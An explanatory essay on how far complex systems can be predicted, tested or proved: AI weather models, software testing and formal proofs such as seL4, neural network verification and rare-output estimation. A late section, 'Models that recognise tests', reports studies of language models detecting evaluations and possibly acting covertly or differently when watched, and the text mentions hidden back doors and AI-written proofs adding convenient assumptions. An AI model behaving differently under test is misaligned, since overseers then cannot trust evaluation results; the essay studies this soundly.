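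Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state to fit GraphCast's forecast to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they extended the fit to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

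Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the adjustments depended on knowing how the weather turned out. Finding such a starting state in real time would also be very hard. Vonich and Hakim found that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. At that rate an error grows about a billionfold in 30 days, so a forecaster would have to match the ideal starting state to roughly one part in a billion. They still concluded that the real atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors may affect the larger scales only weakly.

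Another explanation is that the adjustments partly cancelled GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. Over ten days this worked almost as well as adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers reduced the error at ten days by 71%.

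In another experiment, Vonich and Hakim kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the restriction. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit, because they may have fitted the model too closely to each case. Their original result is weak evidence against the two-week limit.

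### The missing butterfly

Critics also doubt that an AI model can reveal how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted if small errors grow too slowly in the model. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started several AI forecasts from almost identical conditions and found that the differences grew much more slowly than in standard models. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested a wider range of AI models and reported that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit, while in others small errors grew rapidly only because of numerical noise. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year and found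 that the stable ones tended to remove noise added to their inputs.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so a model learns their average effect on the large scales without the errors they produce. They tested this on a simple mathematical system by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Neural networks trained on every variable at every time step showed butterfly-like error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

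Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It comes in versions that advance the weather by 24 hours or by one hour at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim this is the real butterfly effect, because even the hourly training data leave out small-scale processes and some variables. The model produced small-scale variations barely present in those data, which they treat as a warning sign. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate.

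If they are right, AI weather models succeed much as Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules do, by leaving out detail that a forecaster doesn't need. But then an experiment on such a model can't settle how long the real atmosphere is predictable, because the model leaves out the processes that are supposed to set the limit. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, accept that AI models can stay accurate beyond two weeks when their starting states are adjusted, but caution that the method used to find those states does not remove the limits due to chaos.

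Forecasters can look further ahead by predicting averages and probabilities instead of the weather on a particular day. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states cancels some of the random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which this extended useful forecasts to about 23 days. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI model that was trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate and makes long-range forecasts in a single step. Its forecasts are about as good as those of a leading European system. Climate scientists look decades ahead, but they predict only how the statistics of the weather will change. This is difficult because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, no records exist for many of the conditions they have to predict.

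## How much of a program can be tested or proved?

Unlike forecasters, who have to take the atmosphere as it is, engineers can design a program so that they can check it. They can also read its code, which gives them much more information than black-box access. To find out whether the program is correct, they can run it on examples or reason about its code. How much they can learn from the examples depends partly on how many inputs are possible.

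A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in under five seconds, provided it can tell whether each output is correct. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of inputs, which would take the same computer 585 years. Two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 pairs, and testing them all would take about 10^22 years.

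An engineer can still prove that a circuit adds 64-bit numbers correctly, using the same method as for the pocket calculator. In binary, each column has only eight possible inputs to check.

An adder's output depends only on the two numbers it receives. Most programs' output also depends on earlier inputs, so a tester would have to try whole sequences of inputs, which can be any length.

### What a million clean tests show

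A tester who can't try every input can try a random sample. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and she draws n test inputs from the same mix. The chance that it passes every test is

(1 – p)^n ≈ e^(–np),

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the tests would have revealed a failure at least 95% of the time. After n clean tests, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

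This formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A thousand tests without a failure give as much information about the failure rate of a 64-bit adder as about that of the 32-bit function, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. An observer can therefore learn something definite by sampling a system far too large to inspect.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures if a program runs often enough. A million clean tests show only that the rate is below three in a million, so a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests.

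The rule also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about which numbers people divide, and estimated once every 24 days. The assumption fails when an attacker searches for inputs that cause a failure. If a tester tried random settings on the safe with 400 switches, she would correctly conclude that they almost never open it, but a thief with the combination could open it every time.

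### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems, such as aircraft controls, need extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that testing can't establish such rates. In their example, a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

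Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is for engineers to fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

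Alternatively, separate teams could write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that more reliable versions almost never fail together would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

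Cheap computing has weakened part of this argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a program, but a million processors could now run 10^10 hours of simulated flight in about 14 months. It would be harder to build a simulator that produces rare situations as often as real flights do. If the simulator's designers never thought of a situation, the program being tested won't encounter it, however many hours are simulated.

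Testing can still establish very low failure rates for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 months of testing would be enough for a system that receives only one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

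### Testing combinations

Testers can do better than random sampling if they know how programs tend to fail. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, most failures depend on only one or two factors. For example, a program might fail when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. If no failure depended on more than three factors, a tester would only have to try every combination of values for every group of three.

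One test can cover many of these combinations. Ten on-off switches form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight settings, which makes 960 combinations. A single test sets all ten switches, so it covers 120 combinations. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, gives a set of 13 tests, called a covering array, that covers all 960.

The saving is much larger for bigger systems. A system of 34 switches has 1.7 × 10^10 settings, but Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Testing*, reports that 33 tests cover every combination of three switches and 85 tests cover every combination of four. The number of tests grows roughly as

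v^t log n,

where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can have, and t is the number of factors in a combination. Doubling the number of factors therefore adds only a fixed number of tests, and NIST has made covering arrays for more than 2,000 factors. Increasing t is much more expensive.

The evidence for stopping at a small t comes from failures in real programs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, another 30% on two, and almost 90% on three or fewer. NIST has never seen a failure that required more than six factors. It also reports several studies in which testing all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found, and it calls such testing "effectively exhaustive".

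That phrase is too strong, because the evidence mostly covers failures that somebody noticed. A failure that requires 20 factors to coincide is very hard to notice. Suppose the 34-switch system fails only when 20 particular switches have particular settings, chosen at random. Kuhn's 85 tests would then have less than one chance in 10,000 of triggering the failure. A programmer could create such a failure to hide a back door.

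The tester also has to choose the right factors and values. She can't try every temperature, so she picks a few, and a program that fails only at 37.2 degrees may pass all her tests. NIST's rule is a useful observation about ordinary software, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for every program.

### Checking many states at once

A proof covers cases that no tester thought of, and computers can find some proofs automatically. In model checking, a program searches all the states a design can reach for any that break a stated rule. Early model checkers listed the states one by one, so combinatorial explosion limited them to small designs. In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues instead represented whole sets of states by formulas, and reported that their method could handle more than 10^20 states. For example, the short formula "switch 1 is on" describes half of the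 2^300 states of 300 switches.

They stored each formula as a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart that checks one variable at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. For the formula "an odd number of the 300 switches are on", a list of satisfying settings would have 2^299 entries. The flowchart only has to track whether the number of "on" switches so far is odd or even, so it needs one check for the first switch and two for each of the others, or 599 in all.

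The model checker begins with a diagram representing the set of starting states. It works out a diagram of all the states the system can reach in one more step and adds them to the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing, at which point it contains every reachable state. If none of these states breaks the rule, the rule holds in every run, however long.

Burch and colleagues tried this on circuits for a simple processor. The version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. The diagrams grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because each column of digits passes little more than a carry to the next. Later refinements handled systems with more than 10^120 states, which is beyond Lloyd's limit for the whole universe.

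The method fails for some fairly small circuits, such as multipliers, where much more information passes between columns and the diagrams quickly become too large to handle. Burch and colleagues did not claim to have improved the worst case, and model checkers still can't handle some large industrial designs. How hard a design is to check depends less on how many states it has than on how its parts affect each other.

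### The proof of seL4

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what programs do, but people can still prove things about a particular program. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, or small core of an operating system. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's C code always does what a precise specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers all but the roughly 1,200 lines that start it up.

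The specification describes an abstract machine, defining what each request to the kernel should do but not how the code does it. Klein and colleagues defined which states of the real code correspond to which states of the abstract machine. They then proved that whenever the two are in corresponding states and the code takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step that leaves them in corresponding states again. So if the two start in corresponding states, they stay that way forever. The proof covers every step from every such state, so the number of states doesn't matter.

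Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout every run, such as that certain lists in memory never loop back on themselves. The proof needed more than 150 of them. It covers anything that programs running on the kernel might do, including attacking it. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

The researchers wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. It took about 20 person-years, 9 of them spent on general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team designed the kernel to be easy to verify, for example by running it on a single processor and switching off interrupts most of the time. Before the team began to verify the C code,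 students and other developers had found 16 defects in it, and verification found another 144.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to security properties and to the binary code that the processor runs. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. They have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The developers have an interest in this result, but the contrast within one project is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

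### Proofs written by AI

When proving fewer than 10,000 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, few programs were worth proving. Language models are now reducing the work required. A proof may be hard to find, but a small, trusted program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Results on small tasks have depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write short programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, which finds many proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, which needs more explicit proofs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same 77 classical algorithms in each language, and the best success rates were 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) reported that general-purpose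 models failed to prove a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of corrections.

Later in 2026, teams used AI agents on whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many agents working in parallel on a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The agents wrote 1.6 million lines for Rocq, another proof checker. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

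A team at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware). The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to check the binary instructions and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

The models' own developers reported some of the largest results. A proof's length is also a poor measure of how much it proves. The security properties in Anthropic's project, for example, are narrower than the full correctness that Klein and colleagues proved. Even so, AI has made some proofs practical that used to take too much work. It has also produced proofs that nobody will read. Reading 180 million lines at one line a second, without stopping, would take nearly six years. People can learn from such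 a proof that a property holds without learning why.

They then depend on the checker, which can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a bug in Lean of the kind that can let a checker accept a false proof. It concludes that AI-written Lean code is real evidence, but that people need to test it before relying on it. A model might, for instance, add an assumption that makes the theorem easy to prove. The xv6 team guards against this by having the computer list every assumption behind the team's main theorem each time it checks the proof.

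### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They replied that their specification is a third the size of the code, written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it.

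This problem matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and choosing realistic assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point seems right. It is much harder to specify that a user's data stays private than to specify the addition of two numbers. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that it is harder still to state what a model that generates text should do.

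A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that are assumed to work correctly, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware itself. A misbehaving device that can write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel. The security proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, none of the proof's predictions are guaranteed to hold.

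If an assumption is wrong, the theorem is still true but may not apply to a real computer. Proving more about the hardware replaces the assumptions with lower-level ones, and the lowest are always claims about the physical world that people have to test. A larger system also depends on how its parts work together, so a proof about the kernel doesn't show that the programs running on it are safe.

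Engineers who have a proof therefore still run tests. seL4's developers run hundreds for every change to the code. Some tests check parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as how the kernel manages the processor's fast memory. Others run code that the proof already covers, to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

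## How much of a neural network can be checked?

People wrote seL4's code, and an engineer who wants to prove something about it can find out what each line is for. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the network performs well. Anyone with the weights can read every one and calculate the network's output for any input with simple arithmetic. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights, which a laptop can read in about a second. But the weights come with no explanation of what they are for, and nobody can list what the network does for every input.

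A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000^24, or 10^120, different prompts of 24 tokens. This number equals Lloyd's limit on the operations the universe can have performed so far. Twenty-four tokens make about one long sentence, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that an observer with black-box access to a model may have to try every prompt to be sure that a property always holds. They propose replacing the model with a simpler machine that is easier to analyse. However, their conversion starts from a table with a row and a column for every string up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, the table would have about 10^20 entries.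 An observer has to use the model's weights to avoid a table this large.

### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Many networks consist of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results, and then add a constant. If the total z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. This rule is called ReLU.

According to Dolcetti and colleagues, a property to verify usually consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. A property might require that a network never advise a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away.

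A network's inputs can vary continuously, so nobody could list them all. But a network with k units has at most 2^k patterns of active and inactive units. Within one pattern the whole network is linear, because each active unit passes on its sum unchanged and each inactive unit contributes nothing. Linear programming can then quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the property, so a verifier could settle the question by solving at most 2^k linear problems. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and therefore up to 2^300 patterns.

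*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that checks whether any allowed input can make a ReLU network produce a forbidden output, and tests it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It also shows that this problem is NP-complete when the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are defined by linear constraints. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gives a different argument that the problem is in NP and proves that it remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

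It is fairly easy to see why the problem is hard, because a small network can represent the lamp problem. Let each input x be 1 if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. For the condition "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on", use the unit

ReLU(x₂ – x₁ – x₃),

which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per condition gives the number of conditions that fail. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so each switch needs a further pair of units, ReLU(x) – ReLU(2x – 1). This difference is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Both totals can be zero at once only if some setting of the switches lights the lamp. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every lamp problem.

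### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers try to avoid going through all the patterns by calculating limits on what each unit can output. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x) – ReLU(x – 1)

for x between 0 and 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method treats each unit separately. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference is between –1 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the property. To reach 2, the first unit would need x = 2 while the second needed x ≤ 1.

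Splitting removes the contradiction. The first unit always outputs x in this range, so the formula depends only on whether the second unit is active. If it is inactive, x is at most 1 and the output is x, which lies between 0 and 1. If it is active, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds.

Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. Instead of giving the second unit a fixed range, a verifier can enclose its output between two straight lines:

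α(x – 1) ≤ ReLU(x – 1) ≤ x/2,

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The network's output is then at least x – x/2, which is never negative, and at most x – α(x – 1), which is never more than 2 – α. Setting α = 1 gives the true range of 0 to 1 without any splitting. In a network with many layers, the gaps between such lines and the units' real outputs add up, so even the best choice of lines may leave the bounds too loose.

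Modern verifiers therefore combine the two methods:

1. They search for an input that breaks the property, and stop if they find one.
2. They calculate bounds for the whole range of inputs, and stop if these prove the property.
3. Otherwise they pick a unit that could be either active or inactive, and split the problem into those two cases.
4. They calculate new bounds for each case and split again wherever the property remains unproved.

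Suppose the bounds show that 280 of a network's 300 units can't change state within the range of inputs being checked. Then at most 2^20 patterns (about a million) remain, and good bounds can rule out many of these at once. In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verifiers. The main part had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The table gives some examples.

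| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| Power-grid model | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a set amount |
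| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

Verifiers have improved. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. But many of the competition's properties, including all those for VGG-16, concern small changes to one particular input. A proof that such changes won't alter the label of one photograph of a dog doesn't cover the next photograph. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a property is to check, because if only one pixel can change slightly, most of a large network's units may stay in the same state.

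Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, just as seL4's designers wrote code that was easier to prove correct. Such training can reduce accuracy. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correctly classified if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each.

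Verifiers can also be wrong. One leading tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results, so an input very close to the limit may break a property on one machine and not on another. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

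Language models are much harder to verify. Some have hundreds of billions of parameters, and their units affect each other in more complicated ways. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified individual layers of GPT-2, checking how closely simpler networks imitated them. They considered every version of a sentence that replaces words with synonyms. They enclosed the numbers that represent each word's synonyms in a region, so they didn't have to list every version. Following these regions through the whole network often made the bounds too loose to be useful.

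They suggest verifying each layer separately, like the columns of the pocket calculator, and proving that its outputs always fall within the range of inputs already checked for the next layer. So far the checked ranges are too small to contain the previous layer's outputs, in one case by a factor of five. Ladner and Althoff concluded that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports bounds, computed in about a second per example, for single attention layers of GPT-2, which is tiny compared with current models.

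### Understanding a network shortens the proof

These verifiers use the weights without anyone having to understand what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether understanding a network would make proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They could test every network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, which took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per network and showed that their average accuracy was 99.92%.

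Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks did this. A transformer gives each number in its input some attention, which determines how much that number affects the output. In these networks, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest usually got most of it. The network then copied the number it attended to most. The order of the numbers hardly mattered.

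The proof replaces most of the inputs with a few extreme cases. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 60, 23. The attention mechanism takes a weighted average, so the effect of a mixture of numbers lies between the effects of the numbers in it. Roughly speaking, if the network picks 60 when 5s replace the 17, and also when 17s replace the 5, it must pick 60 for the original input, so the proof only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers. It took about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

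Using more of their explanation, Gross and colleagues reduced the work to about 2^21 operations, but the guaranteed accuracy fell to 70.2%, even though the networks were as accurate as before. The guarantee fell because the explanation left out small parts of the calculation that looked like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way those parts could combine. In some versions the guarantee was only about 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from guessing.

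This could be a serious obstacle for larger networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, an observer could have good evidence that a network works and still be unable to prove it without an enormous calculation. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

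Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks for which researchers had proposed two competing explanations, and offers a new one that leads to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound part of a network with work roughly proportional to its number of weights, instead of running it on every input.

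Until recently, researchers had to write such a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, to construct one from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into simpler features. The approach may eventually help with large models, but so far the evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it comes from networks doing simple mathematical tasks.

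### Estimating rare behaviour without a proof

An observer who can't prove that a network never does something may still be able to estimate how often it does. By the 3/n rule, showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion prompts takes three billion tests in which it never occurs. Several methods are designed to estimate the rate with far fewer tests.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes this a well-defined problem. Given a type of text, such as Spanish, and a token that the model would very rarely produce after it, the task is to estimate the probability that this token is the model's top choice after a random piece of such text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using small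 transformers with one, two or four layers.

One method, importance sampling, estimates how often a model will output a rare token. It searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for how much more often it picked those inputs than they would occur naturally. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero, which may be falsely reassuring.

Another method divides the network's internal activity for each sampled text into a part that favours the rare token and a part that doesn't, then combines parts from different samples. A thousand samples give a million combinations, a few of which may produce the token even if no sample did. But this assumes that the two parts vary independently, which they often don't. The method also tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

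Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the samples of internal activity that come closest to producing the token, generates new samples like them, and repeats. If one sample in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. With a thousand samples per stage, the method needs thousands of samples instead of billions, though generating them takes additional work. Its accuracy depends on how well a fitted statistical model describes the network's real activity.

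The best method depends on which errors matter most. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best alternative on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly matched it on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that combines parts of different samples could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate on average, but they had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

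These methods are promising, but nobody has shown that they work for complicated behaviour in large models. Producing one particular token is much easier to define than, say, helping a user commit fraud. The estimates also apply only to the chosen type of text, not to an attacker's prompts.

### Nobody can prove what nobody can define

Proofs and estimates both require an exact description of the behaviour being checked. The method of Gross and colleagues can handle any measure of performance that has a formal specification. Honesty has no such specification, and a faster verifier would not provide one. To check whether a language model is honest, one would have to define what it believes and when its words are misleading, in terms that a verifier could apply to weights and tokens.

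Engineers could train a second network to judge whether the first is honest, then try to prove that the first always passes. A simpler case in the 2026 competition shows the weakness of this approach. One network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. The property can still hold if the second network misreads a badly drawn picture, because the proof doesn't refer to what a person would see.

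The sentence classifier in the competition has a similar weakness. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for its paraphrases. The box may contain sentences with a different meaning and leave out paraphrases that nobody thought of.

Some narrower properties are easy to define exactly, such as never outputting a certain password or never authorising a payment above a certain amount. But an engineer doesn't need to verify the network to enforce these, because a filter like the one Melo and colleagues proposed would be enough.

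### Models that recognise tests

Most of what people know about large language models therefore comes from testing them. People can judge whether an answer is dishonest without a formal definition of dishonesty, and the 3/n rule applies to their judgements too. But the rule holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and a language model can sometimes distinguish the two and could then behave differently when tested.

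*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple formula applied to any of the models' activity would identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the models use the distinction, and the formula may partly be detecting differences in style.

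Newer models may recognise tests more often while mentioning it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An observer who relied on such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

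A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly.

A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the 3/n rule slightly or severely. Suppose a model recognises 45.5% of a million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 545,000 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so if it passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 to about 5.5 in a million. If the model recognised every test, a million passes would put no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. The tester usually doesn't know which case she is in, and she can't find out by running more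 tests of the same kind.

A proof that covered every prompt would avoid this problem, but no one can yet produce one for a large language model. An observer who has the weights can look for signs of recognition that don't appear in the model's answers. She may still miss some behaviours, because a developer could plant ones that are provably as hard to detect as a cipher is to break.

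## Can a short explanation of a large model be true?

Someone who can't prove what a large network will do may still hope to explain how it works. An explanation is an account of a system that is simpler than the system and that some audience can use, so it is a kind of compression. Compression can be exact, as when a computer stores a million repetitions of "01" as one short instruction and recovers every digit, or it can lose detail permanently, as a thumbnail of a large photograph does. Whether a short explanation of a network can be exact depends on how much structure the network's behaviour has.

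### Simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator.

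Rao's theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f couldn't be longer than the one for g. That contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

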